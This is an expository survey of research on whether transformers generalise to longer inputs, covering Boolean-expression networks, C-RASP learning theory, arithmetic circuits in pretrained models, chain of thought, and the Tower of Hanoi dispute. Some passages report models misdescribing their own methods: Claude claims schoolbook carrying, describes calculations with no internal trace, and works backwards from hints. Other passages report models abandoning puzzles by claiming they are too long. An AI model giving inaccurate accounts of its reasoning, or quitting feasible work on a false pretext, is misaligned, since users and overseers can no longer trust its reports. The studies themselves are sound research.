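Even a rare flip-flop error shows that a network doesn't compute the intended function exactly, but it doesn't show whether the network learned to look up the wrong information or doesn't distinguish the right information clearly enough. Chiang and Cholak's hand-built transformer shows that the second problem can occur without the first. Its method is correct at every length, but its margin becomes so small on long strings that a slight inaccuracy could change the answer.

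One can sharpen a trained network's attention without retraining it and see whether the errors disappear. If they do, the right token already had the highest score. The small gain in Veličković and colleagues' experiment suggests that insufficiently sharp attention caused only a few of the errors there, although adjusting the temperature in a better way might have corrected more.

Researchers can also measure where a model's attention goes when it makes a mistake. *Attend or Perish* (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion weights on short inputs for several tasks, then tested it on longer ones. When reversing strings, the model gave the necessary tokens about half as much attention in wrong answers as in right ones, as expected from dispersion. On a version of the flip-flop task with two stored bits, it was right on 99.2% of strings up to ten times longer than those in training.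 In its few wrong answers, it gave the necessary tokens about twice as much attention as in the right ones. This measure leaves out part of the network's computation, but it suggests that the model had found the relevant instructions and went wrong afterwards. This version of the task also includes an instruction that flips a stored bit, so the model may have miscounted the flips.

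## Boolean expressions and guarantees for every length

Every test stops at some length, so being certain that a network works at every length requires a proof, either about the network itself or about how it learns. A proof of the first kind exists for a tiny transformer, with 280 learnable parameters, that evaluates Boolean expressions. These expressions combine true (1) and false (0) using AND (∧), OR (∨) and NOT (∼). Ito, Puri and colleagues (*Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, 2026) trained this design on expressions of depth 1 and 2. Depth is the number of operations nested inside one another, so (1 ∨ 0) has depth 1 and ((1 ∨ 0) ∧ (∼0)) has depth 2. The trained networks evaluated expressions of up to depth 30 without an error.

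### One level of brackets at a time

Every operation in an expression must have its own pair of brackets. The network applies a single transformer layer over and over, and each round evaluates the most deeply nested brackets. To find them, it gives each token $x_j$ a value $g(x_j)$, which should be 1 for an opening bracket, −1 for a closing bracket and 0 for anything else. It then computes the nesting level at each position $i$:

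$$D_i = \max\Big(\sum_{j \le i} g(x_j),\; -\sum_{j \ge i} g(x_j)\Big)$$

The first sum counts the open brackets from the left. The second counts them from the right, so that a closing bracket gets the same level as the contents of its pair. The model evaluates the tokens with the highest level. Within each pair of brackets, attention collects the operator and its inputs, and a small network looks up the result. The result replaces the operator, and the other tokens in those brackets become blank. The process repeats until no brackets remain.

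Here is an expression of depth 3, one level deeper than any in training:

| Round | Expression | Innermost brackets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ((∼(1 ∧ 0)) ∧ (0 ∨ 1)) | (1 ∧ 0) | 0 |
| 2 | ((∼0) ∧ (0 ∨ 1)) | (∼0) and (0 ∨ 1) | 1 and 1 |
| 3 | (1 ∧ 1) | (1 ∧ 1) | 1 |

The network could evaluate (0 ∨ 1) in the first round, but evaluates it in the second because the subexpression is only two levels deep.

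### What the network has to learn

Most of this procedure is built in, including the counting, the separation of one pair of brackets from another, the repetition and the stopping rule. Training sets the seven values of $g$ (one for each kind of token), 56 numbers that control attention, and 217 weights in the lookup network. The training data contained every expression of depth 1 and 2, and specified where the network should put the answer.

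The values of $g$ have to be exact. If an opening bracket counted as 0.99 and a closing one as −1, the count would be off by a whole level after 100 pairs. Ito and colleagues therefore get each value by rounding an adjustable number to −1 if it is below −0.5, to 1 if it is above 0.5, and to 0 in between. They also round the attention numbers and the looked-up results to 0 or 1. Rounding would normally block training, because a small change to the underlying number usually has no effect on the output. Training therefore adjusts the underlying numbers as if there were no rounding. Once a number crosses the right threshold, its rounded value is exactly right.

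Training converged for nine of ten random seeds. The researchers tested 100 expressions at each depth from 3 to 30, the longest with 7,441 tokens, and every answer was right. Networks of the same design did equally well on nested arithmetic modulo 10 and on nested list operations such as taking a maximum.

For comparison, Ito and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer on the same expressions. It also repeated its layer, and it was told how many rounds to run. With three positional encodings, it scored at least 98% at depth 2 but only 50% to 61% at depth 3, where guessing gives 50%. So the brackets alone don't make the task easy, and success depends heavily on the built-in procedure. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a network can be exact than that training can discover an algorithm by itself.

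### What the proof covers

Ito and colleagues prove that each round evaluates all the innermost brackets correctly and reduces the depth by one, so an expression of depth $d$ takes $d$ rounds. The proof applies to a network with parameters set by hand. Training produced the same values of $g$ but often different attention values, so the current proof doesn't cover the trained networks. Extending it looks feasible, because there are only eight different innermost operations if order is ignored, and rounding turns each result back into an exact token. The design does not handle expressions that aren't fully bracketed, or long addition with carries.

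Rounding also makes the intermediate results readable. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) reports that other transformers that repeat their layers may give correct answers on longer problems without recovering the true intermediate steps. It attributes this to some tasks discarding information along the way. For example, 0 ∧ *x* is 0 whatever *x* is, so a network can get the answer right without working out *x*. This is another reason to doubt the converse claim.

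### Programs that count

The second kind of proof shows that a learner given long enough examples must end up with the right algorithm. It relies on C-RASP, a small programming language that makes the idea behind the RASP-L conjecture precise. At each position, a C-RASP program can check which token is there, count the positions so far that meet a condition, and add, subtract or compare counts. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give a program that checks whether brackets match and are nested at most four deep:

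1. At each position, subtract the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones, and check that the result is between 0 and 4.
2. Check that this was true at every earlier position.
3. At the end, check that the two numbers are equal.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* proves a guarantee for tasks with such a program. For each length $n$, an idealised learner picks a transformer that is right on all inputs up to length $n/2$ and is close to the simplest possible, measured by properties such as the number of layers and the size of the weights. From some $n$ onwards, the chosen transformer is right on all inputs up to length $n$. The guarantee holds because the preference for simplicity leaves only finitely many algorithms to consider. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, and the learner drops it once the training examples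 reach that length. The theorem doesn't give the length needed to rule out all the wrong ones.

Parity, addition, copying with repeats and a simplified flip-flop have no such program. The proof for copying and addition depends on how much information can pass from the first half of an input to the second. A count of up to 1,000 tokens takes about ten bits, so a program with a few counts can pass on only a few dozen bits, while copying 1,000 random bits requires passing on all 1,000.

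These results predict experiments well. The same paper tested transformers on 17 formal languages that finite automata can recognise, training on strings of up to 50 tokens and testing on strings of up to 150. The transformers generalised on the 13 languages that have a C-RASP program and failed on the four that don't. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* gives an algorithm that decides whether a given language of this kind has a C-RASP program. Small details of a language can matter. Transformers' results on longer strings differed sharply between strings built from the blocks *ab* and *aabb* and strings built from *ab* and *bbaa*.

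### How long the training examples must be

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, show that a learner can identify any finite automaton with $c$ states from all strings of up to $2c-2$ tokens by always picking the smallest automaton that fits. Parity needs two states, so strings of up to two bits are enough. This guarantee depends on the learner as much as on the data. Transformers don't search among automata, so they still fail at parity when trained on much longer strings.

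Chen and colleagues also prove that one can compute a sufficient training length for a class of programs exactly when an algorithm can decide whether any two given programs in the class agree on every input. For one-layer C-RASP programs, the sufficient length grows with the square of the largest constant in the program. Yang and colleagues prove that no computable bound on this length exists for the full class of C-RASP programs with two or more layers.

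Their proof uses programs that check whether the letter counts in a string solve an equation. For example, a string can represent $3 \times 2 = 6$ with three *x*s followed by two blocks, each containing three *z*s and a *y*, for a total of six *z*s. A program can check this pattern by comparing counts. A program that accepts only solutions to a given equation agrees with one that rejects everything on all strings shorter than the smallest solution, and Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no method can decide for every equation whether a whole-number solution exists. This is a version of the plus and quus problem that a transformer can run, and the length at which the two programs first differ may be greater than any that could be calculated in advance.

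Real computers round numbers to a fixed number of bits. Yang and colleagues show that if a transformer also rounds inside attention, a bound does exist, but it grows exponentially with the transformer's size and precision, which can't be improved in the worst case. With $p$ bits, a transformer can check whether a string contains at least $2^p$ copies of the letter *a*. On strings shorter than $2^p$, it behaves like a transformer that always answers no. For $p = 20$, telling the two apart takes an input of more than a million tokens.

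Many tasks are far from this worst case. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, derive bounds for restricted one- and two-layer transformers by replacing each long input with a short one that has nearly the same effect. For example, if only the proportions of different tokens matter, a 30-token input can replace a 3,000-token one. But one of the bounds includes the sixth power of the vocabulary size, which is a million for a vocabulary of ten tokens. This makes such bounds more useful for seeing what makes a task harder than for choosing a training length.

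### When a few long strings do more than many short ones

In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) also take the number of examples into account. They study transformers with fixed precision and no positional encoding, and compare the learned transformer with the correct one as both read a string. The comparison passes through a series of stages and never returns to an earlier one. If there are up to $C$ stages, strings shorter than $C$ may never reach the stage where the two transformers disagree.

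With an alphabet of $s$ letters, a random string of length $C$ may have only a $1/s^C$ chance of passing through every stage, but at length $sC$ the chance is at least one half. So for two letters and 20 stages, doubling the length from 20 to 40 cuts the number of examples the bound requires by a factor of at least 500,000. Beyond that length, further increases help less, and the number of examples matters more.

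One of Henry and colleagues' test tasks is detecting whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared. Only about one random 15-letter string in 335,000 contains all of them, compared with 92% of 75-letter strings. Longer training lists helped the sorting networks for a similar reason. Henry and colleagues confirmed the general pattern with ordinary training, testing networks on strings five times longer than those in training. They included only networks with perfect training accuracy, and they acknowledge that their theory can't yet give realistic numbers for particular models.

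*Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) suggests why ordinary training often misses an exact solution even when one exists. It estimates the share of a one-layer transformer's possible parameter settings that give the correct output on every input of length $n$. This share stays roughly constant for a task about the first token, shrinks in proportion to $1/n^3$ for a lookup task, so that doubling the length cuts it to about an eighth, and is zero for parity. The order matches how difficult it was to extend these tasks to longer inputs in earlier experiments.

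### Limits on chain of thought

A transformer that writes out its steps can in principle carry out any computation. One that answers directly is limited to a class of problems called TC⁰, which circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve using gates that count their inputs. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers*, prove that this advantage disappears if the written steps must also come with the C-RASP guarantee. With a fixed vocabulary and standard positional encodings, every yes-or-no task that meets this requirement is in TC⁰. Researchers believe that evaluating Boolean expressions of unlimited depth is not. (Ito and colleagues' network falls outside the theorem because it repeats its layer instead of writing out steps.)

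Two familiar obstacles are copying text with repeats and finding the latest value of something. Kraus and colleagues solve the first by giving each item a unique label, much like an index hint. For the second, they have the model record changes, such as "0 to 1", instead of values. If a bit starts at 0, its current value is the number of changes from 0 to 1 minus the number from 1 to 0, so the model only has to count. They prove that, with this format and a supply of labels that grows with the problem, an idealised learner can extend any computation to longer inputs.

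Their format for parity also relies on counting. The model writes "even", "odd", "even" and so on until it has written one more word than the input has ones. For 1101 it writes four words, ending with "odd". Transformers trained on inputs of up to 30 tokens handled inputs twice as long with this format but failed with a standard one. Including labels in the prompt's examples also generally helped three existing language models with longer problems.

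### From theorems to working models

The idealised learner in most of these theorems sees every input up to the training length and fits them all perfectly. There are more than a quadrillion strings of 50 bits, so real training covers only a tiny fraction of them. Yang and colleagues argue that their negative results apply even more strongly to ordinary training, which has less data. Their argument holds for guarantees that cover a whole class of programs, but a particular task may still be easy to learn from short examples.

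Calculating a sufficient training length also requires some idea of how complex the target program is. Someone who can write that program can usually get exact answers more simply by running it.

One can read these results as showing that guarantees are possible wherever a task is formal, and deployed models perform some formal tasks. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* gives the examples of matching brackets in structured output and tracking an agent's workflow. Theory can help predict which formal tasks of this kind a transformer will extend to longer inputs.

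A more sceptical reading is that the guarantees don't reach general-purpose models. Ito and colleagues' networks have a few hundred to a few thousand parameters, and those that Kraus and colleagues trained have 25 million. More fundamentally, nobody has an exact definition of a correct answer to most requests an assistant receives, so nobody can prove its answers to them correct. The two readings are compatible, because a single response can involve some tasks with an exact definition of correctness and others without one. A proof that a model always closes its brackets would guarantee that a long list of invoices is in the right format, but not that the amounts are right.

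## Arithmetic inside pretrained language models

An assistant that fills in invoices has to get the sums right. General language models pick up arithmetic during pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. Several research groups have studied how these models answer short problems like 226 − 68 in one step, and the methods they found don't look much like the one taught in school.

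### Finding the neurons that matter

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four pretrained models, mainly Llama3-8B. Llama 3 models encode every whole number up to 999 as a single token, so the prompt "226 − 68 =" has four tokens and the answer has one. So the model has to compute the answer in a single pass through its layers.

Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and contains thousands of neurons. Neuron $n$ computes a single number $a_n$, its activation, from the token's current representation. It then contributes a fixed list of numbers $v_n$, multiplied by that activation, to the layer's output:

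$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_n a_n v_n$$

Because the contributions simply add up, researchers can study what each neuron contributes. To find the important ones, Nikankin and colleagues used a method called activation patching:

1. Run the model on 226 − 68, where the answer is 158, and on an unrelated problem such as 21 + 17, where it is 38.
2. Run the first problem again, but replace the output of one part of the model with the output that the same part gave on the second problem.
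3. Measure how far the probabilities shift from 158 towards 38.

A part of the model matters if patching it shifts the output a lot. Only a few attention heads mattered, and they mostly copied the two numbers and the operator to the final token. The feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then produced the answer. When the researchers kept only the important parts and fixed all others at their average output, the model retained 96% of its performance, measured by the score of the correct answer relative to the highest score. They also patched single neurons and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for each of the four basic operations.

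### A bag of heuristics

Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active in subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to even numbers, results with a certain last digit or remainder, or two identical numbers. Nikankin and colleagues call each such rule a heuristic and the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

No single heuristic gives the answer, but a few together can single out one number. Suppose that some neurons favour results from 150 to 180, others favour results ending in 8, and others favour results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7:

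| Possible answer | From 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 4 | Rules matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 165 | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| 168 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 88 | no | yes | yes | 2 |

Each rule raises the score of every number that fits it, and only 158 fits all three.

An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one heuristic. Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on problems to which it applied by an average of 29 points, from a baseline of 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. Switching off neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of unrelated neurons.

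These experiments are good evidence that the neurons carry out the arithmetic, but weaker evidence that the heuristics fully describe what the neurons do. The researchers chose the categories by looking at the patterns, and a 60% overlap between the problems that most activated a neuron and those predicted by the heuristic was enough to count as a match. The description is also little help in predicting which problems the model will get wrong. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the problems the model got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons together raised the correct answer's score slightly less.

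### Two paths to 36 + 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. It uses the method from *Circuit Tracing*, in which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues train a more readable substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, then trace which of the substitute's components influence one another on a given prompt.

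When Claude adds 36 and 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92, and another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95.

Neither path computes the sum alone, but together they can give the exact answer. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is closest to the right one. For longer numbers, the estimate must have a much smaller percentage error. If the sum is about a million and the estimate is accurate to within 1%, it may be 10,000 too high or too low, which leaves about 2,000 candidates with the right last digit. A model with only these two paths would therefore do well on short sums and fail on long ones.

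A narrow arithmetic rule can apply in many kinds of text. The component that handles a 6 and a 9 in written sums is also active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the sum is 36 + 1959. Replacing the component with the one for two nines changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

When asked how it got 95, Claude said it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own method of doing arithmetic. A model's account of its method is therefore poor evidence about its learned algorithm. Even on short prompts, the tracing captures only a fraction of the computation, and some of its results may be artefacts of the substitute model.

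### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give an account that sounds more like a single algorithm. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In these models, the representation of a number $a$ closely fits a combination of

$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

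The first term places numbers along a line. Each pair of cosine and sine places them around a circle that repeats after $T$ numbers, so the circle for $T = 10$ records the last digit. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. The models can then add two numbers by adding their angles, as in the clock solution for modular addition. For 36 + 59, two of the circles give:

| Circle | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Result |
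|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T = 10$ | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | ends in 5 |
| $T = 100$ | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

To test whether the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with one number changed, then inserted a fitted helix for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the original answer's score 86% as much as inserting the real representation did. They couldn't isolate the step in which the network adds the angles. The account also fits Llama3.1-8B less well than GPT-J and Pythia, and they think it probably uses a modified method. Llama3.1-8B is also the most accurate of the three, getting 98% of sums right, compared with 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia.

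GPT-J's mistakes support the account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly ten too low and 27.9% exactly ten too high. Numbers ten apart sit at the same point on the circles for 2, 5 and 10, and only 36° apart on the circle for 100, so they should be easy to confuse. Answers that were ten too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than ten, which counts against the alternative explanation that the model forgot to carry.

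Rotations and heuristics may partly be two descriptions of the same computation. A neuron that responds to even results depends on the information on the circle for 2, and one that responds to a range of results depends on the line or the largest circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activity of important neurons in GPT-J repeats with the same four periods. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such periodic features matter but regard them as only part of the mechanism. As with clocks and pizzas, whether the model has "an algorithm" depends partly on how detailed a description one uses.

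### The same sum in symbols, words and code

A model may solve a problem in one format and fail on the same problem in another. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested Llama3-8B on 2,520 multiplications with answers below 1,000. The model got 75.4% right when they were written in symbols, 65.3% as word problems and 96.9% as Python code.

The researchers identified the important neurons separately for each format and found a set common to all three. Disabling these neurons quickly destroyed performance, while disabling equally many random ones had little effect. They then took problems that the model solved as code or in words but not in symbols, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication.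 Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that these failures mostly come from different activity in shared neurons rather than from separate mechanisms for each format. However, the shared neurons include those that write the answer, so the repair, which copies their activity, may simply insert a finished answer without showing what went wrong earlier. The neurons' roles also varied somewhat across formats. Only 30.6% of the neurons matched exactly the same types of heuristic in all three, although the matches overlapped considerably.

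The results still make the diagnosis step harder to apply to pretrained models because, as in state tracking, a model that fails in one format may not fail in another.

### Multiplication in 2023

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) make the best-known argument that language models match patterns instead of calculating. They tested the models of early 2023 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 59% of the time. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to almost zero on the largest, which had five digits in each number.

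GPT-3 fine-tuned on about 1.8 million multiplications was almost perfect on new problems of the trained sizes but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included every written step. Training far beyond the point where accuracy levelled off made no difference. It cost $50,000 without the written steps and $40,000 with them.

Dziri and colleagues tried to explain this by splitting each calculation into fragments. Multiplying 35 by 90 involves 9 × 35, which in turn involves 9 × 5 = 45 and 9 × 3 + 4 = 31, giving 315. A model trained on this fragment could reuse the result without calculating it. Fragments behind correct answers appeared in the training data much more often than those behind wrong answers. This correlation doesn't prove that the model reused results, because common fragments are probably simpler too, so a model that calculated might also do better on them.

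The models also often got the first and last digits of a product right when the answer as a whole was wrong. Those digits depend mostly on the first and last digits of the two factors, so a model can get them without doing the full calculation, much as Claude's two paths find a rough size and a last digit. When models wrote out the steps for multiplying a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size missing from their training, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the steps. The models can't have reached those answers just by following the steps as written.

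Dziri and colleagues suggested that transformers might be inherently limited on such tasks, partly because small errors accumulate over many steps. Their measurements accurately describe the models of the time but are now out of date. The failures on larger problems may also come partly from trouble finding the right digits, as with addition in ordinary notation.

### Answering at once or writing out the steps

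More recent models calculate much more accurately when they write out their reasoning, a method called chain of thought. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compared this method with direct answers in three models. It found gains of 54 to 68 percentage points on *GSM8K*, a set of grade-school word problems, and *MATH*, a set of harder competition problems. A Qwen model with seven billion weights went from 23.1% to 91.1% on GSM8K. The average gain was only 3.2 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on a programming test chain of thought lowered the same Qwen model's accuracy from 74.4% to 45.7%.

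Models sometimes reason in writing even when asked for a direct answer, so *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) compares requested direct answers with forced ones. Across 29 models, the median accuracy on GSM8K was 25.9% with forced direct answers and 91.9% with chain of thought. The gap was much smaller in one set of the paper's results, where accuracy was 90.2% with forced direct answers and 96.3% with chain of thought.

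In these tests, the same model can score much higher when it writes out its steps than when it answers directly. The 2023 figures for direct multiplication are therefore a poor guide to a current assistant that reasons in writing first. The tests mostly involve several short calculations in a row, so they don't measure how many digits a current model can multiply.

Theory helps explain the gap. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that no training method can compress the reasoning for a task that requires many sequential steps into a few tokens. Adding meaningless filler tokens for extra computation doesn't help either. Long multiplication may escape this limit because it belongs to TC⁰, the class that bounds what a transformer can do when it answers directly. Training would still have to find a way to multiply directly.

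Frontier models can now do a good deal without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures this as a time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that a model completes half the time without a chain of thought. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the estimate is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The uncertainty is large because the model solves nearly all the tasks in the test. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes using only mathematics tasks.

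The researchers had expected much slower progress. Their earlier study, *Think Fast*, used data up to April 2026 to predict that time horizons without written reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra also did much better than earlier models on tasks that require sequential reasoning, such as looking up one item to find the next. These results are consistent with the theory, which limits how much a given model can do in one pass but doesn't rule out a better model doing more. However, a limit measured on one generation of models, like the multiplication scores of 2023, is a poor guide to what the next generation can do.

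### From heuristics to unreliable answers

A bag of heuristics doesn't necessarily make a model unreliable. Nikankin and colleagues found this kind of mechanism in all four models they studied, and the models' accuracy ranged from very low to nearly perfect. The table shows the percentage of problems with numbers from 0 to 300 and single-token answers that each model got right.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
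|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 23 | 9 | 46 | 64 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30 | 4 | 27 | 75 |
| Llama3-8B | 97 | 96 | 84 | 92 |
| Llama3-70B | 97 | 99 | 99 | 73 |

The division scores of the two weaker models are misleadingly high, because the answers to half of those problems round down to 0. Knowing that a model uses heuristics doesn't tell a user how often it will be wrong. That depends on how well the heuristics cover the inputs that come up and how often the user relies on them. An error rate of 1% is harmless for a rough estimate, but an invoice with 20 such calculations would contain at least one error about 18% of the time, assuming errors are independent.

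Accuracy also depends on the prompt and the range of numbers. GPT-J got 23% of sums right here, but 80.5% in Kantamneni and Tegmark's test, which used smaller numbers and added an instruction to output only a number.

These studies also don't show directly that the heuristics fail on longer inputs. They cover numbers that fit into one token, whereas a longer number takes several, which the model has to combine in some additional way. Nikankin and colleagues note that models with a separate token for each digit might give different results. A rough estimate and a last digit aren't enough for long sums, which is a good reason to expect errors, but this argument assumes that the model has nothing else to rely on.

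A model that writes out its steps can add numbers of any length exactly if its heuristics get all 200 column problems of schoolbook addition right, it copies the digits correctly, and it keeps its place. Each step would still rely on heuristics, but the written procedure would be the intended algorithm. People similarly use memorised times tables in long multiplication.

However, the written steps don't always reflect how the model reached its answer. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found internal signs that it computed the square root of 64 as an intermediate step. When Claude was asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

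For the prediction step, this means that evidence from using a model one way may not apply when it is used another way. Heuristics found in direct answers are weak grounds for distrusting answers that follow a written calculation. Likewise, a developer who tests a model with written reasoning and then turns the reasoning off to save time or money may be deploying a different procedure from the one that passed the test.

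## Tower of Hanoi and logic circuits, with and without code

Writing out the steps helps a language model only if it gets them right, and some problems take hundreds or thousands of steps. The best-known dispute about such problems is over the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle whose solution roughly doubles in length with every extra disk. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that language models can solve it with a few disks but fail completely when a few more are added. Critics replied that the same models can write a short program that solves it for any number of disks.

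### The puzzle

The puzzle has three pegs and $n$ disks of different sizes, which start on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, never puts a larger disk on a smaller one, and has to get the whole stack onto the third peg. The largest disk can move there only when the other $n-1$ disks are on the middle peg. One therefore moves those $n-1$ disks out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the $n-1$ disks on top of it. If $M(n)$ is the number of moves,

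$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \qquad M(1) = 1, \qquad \text{so} \quad M(n) = 2^n - 1$$

Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and twenty take over a million.

Each move is easy to choose. On odd-numbered moves, the smallest disk goes to the next peg, in the same direction around the three pegs each time. The direction depends on whether $n$ is odd or even. Each even-numbered move is the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. As with addition, a bigger puzzle needs more steps of the same kind. Unlike in addition, the question stays almost the same length as the answer grows.

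### Collapse at about eight disks

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. For each model and puzzle size, they collected 25 answers and ran them through a simulator. An answer could use more moves than necessary, but a single illegal move made it wrong.

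Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. The reasoning models' accuracy started to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon reached zero. Versions of the same models without the long chain of thought did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, did worse on medium ones, and also failed on the hardest.

The chain of thought got longer with the number of disks until accuracy was about to collapse, then got shorter as more disks were added, even though the models mostly had plenty of their token allowance left. The effect was strongest in o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues take it as a sign of a fundamental limit on how reasoning models scale.

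They also included pseudocode for the recursive solution above in the prompt. The models then only had to carry it out, which should take much less work than discovering it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. The same happened with Checker Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap sides on a one-dimensional board.

This experiment matters more for the diagnosis step than the collapse does, because the models were given the intended algorithm and did not reliably carry it out.

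### Did the models run out of room?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) is the best-known reply. In its acknowledgements, Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of its objections concerns output limits. The models could write at most 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a complete solution takes about 41,000 tokens with 12 disks and 82,000 with 13. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks.

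But the collapse came at around eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and argues that models cut their answers short before they have to. One model's output stopped with the explanation "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Shojaee and colleagues answer that the first wrong move comes early, typically around move 40 or 50 out of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 out of 1,023 with ten. An illegal move at that point is a mistake even if the model would later have cut its answer short.

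*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) sorted failures on puzzles of up to 12 disks into attempts that a model abandoned because the task was supposedly too long for it, and attempts that it completed incorrectly. Both kinds of failure occur, and the mix depends on the model.

| Model | Gave up | Made errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% | 33.7% |
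| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 94.9% |

The two models at the top are the ones Shojaee and colleagues studied most closely, which supports Lawsen. But Shojaee and colleagues analysed only answers in the requested format, so they may have left out many abandoned attempts.

A model that gives up might also have failed if it had carried on. Igbinedion and colleagues fine-tuned an open OpenAI model with 20 billion weights on successful solutions that contained no complaints about length. The training puzzles had even numbers of disks and the test puzzles odd numbers. With seven disks, the rate of complaints about length fell from 63% to 34%, but the number of puzzles solved rose only from one in 30 to two in 30. With five disks, the number solved rose from 23 to 25. The researchers stress that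 training can change the habit of giving up. Their results also suggest that, for this model at least, most of the abandoned seven-disk puzzles would have ended in errors.

### Impossible crossings and random tokens

In River Crossing, another of the four puzzles, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. For four or more pairs, the boat held three people. Lawsen pointed out that six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that size, so the study had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues withdrew those cases but kept their conclusion, because most models failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings.

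Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their results support a different side on each puzzle. On River Crossing, they used only solvable cases, and the model reliably got even 100 pairs across in a boat for four. A simple method is to send two pairs across and bring one back, which delivers one pair per round trip and takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. The model did worst with four and five pairs in a boat for three, where solutions are much shorter but there are few of them. So a long answer does not by itself make a model fail, and the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty.

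On the Tower of Hanoi, the replication agrees with the Apple study. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position already reached, so no single output had to be long. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks upward. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse, often making legal moves that shifted disks back and forth without getting closer to the solution.

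Another objection is that the failures come from chance, since language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, and one unlucky pick can spoil a long answer. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by making DeepSeek-R1 always output its most probable token. It collapsed at eight disks, whereas with random picks it had solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. Random picks are therefore not the main cause. The most probable token can also be wrong, though, so the test doesn't rule out a build-up of small errors.

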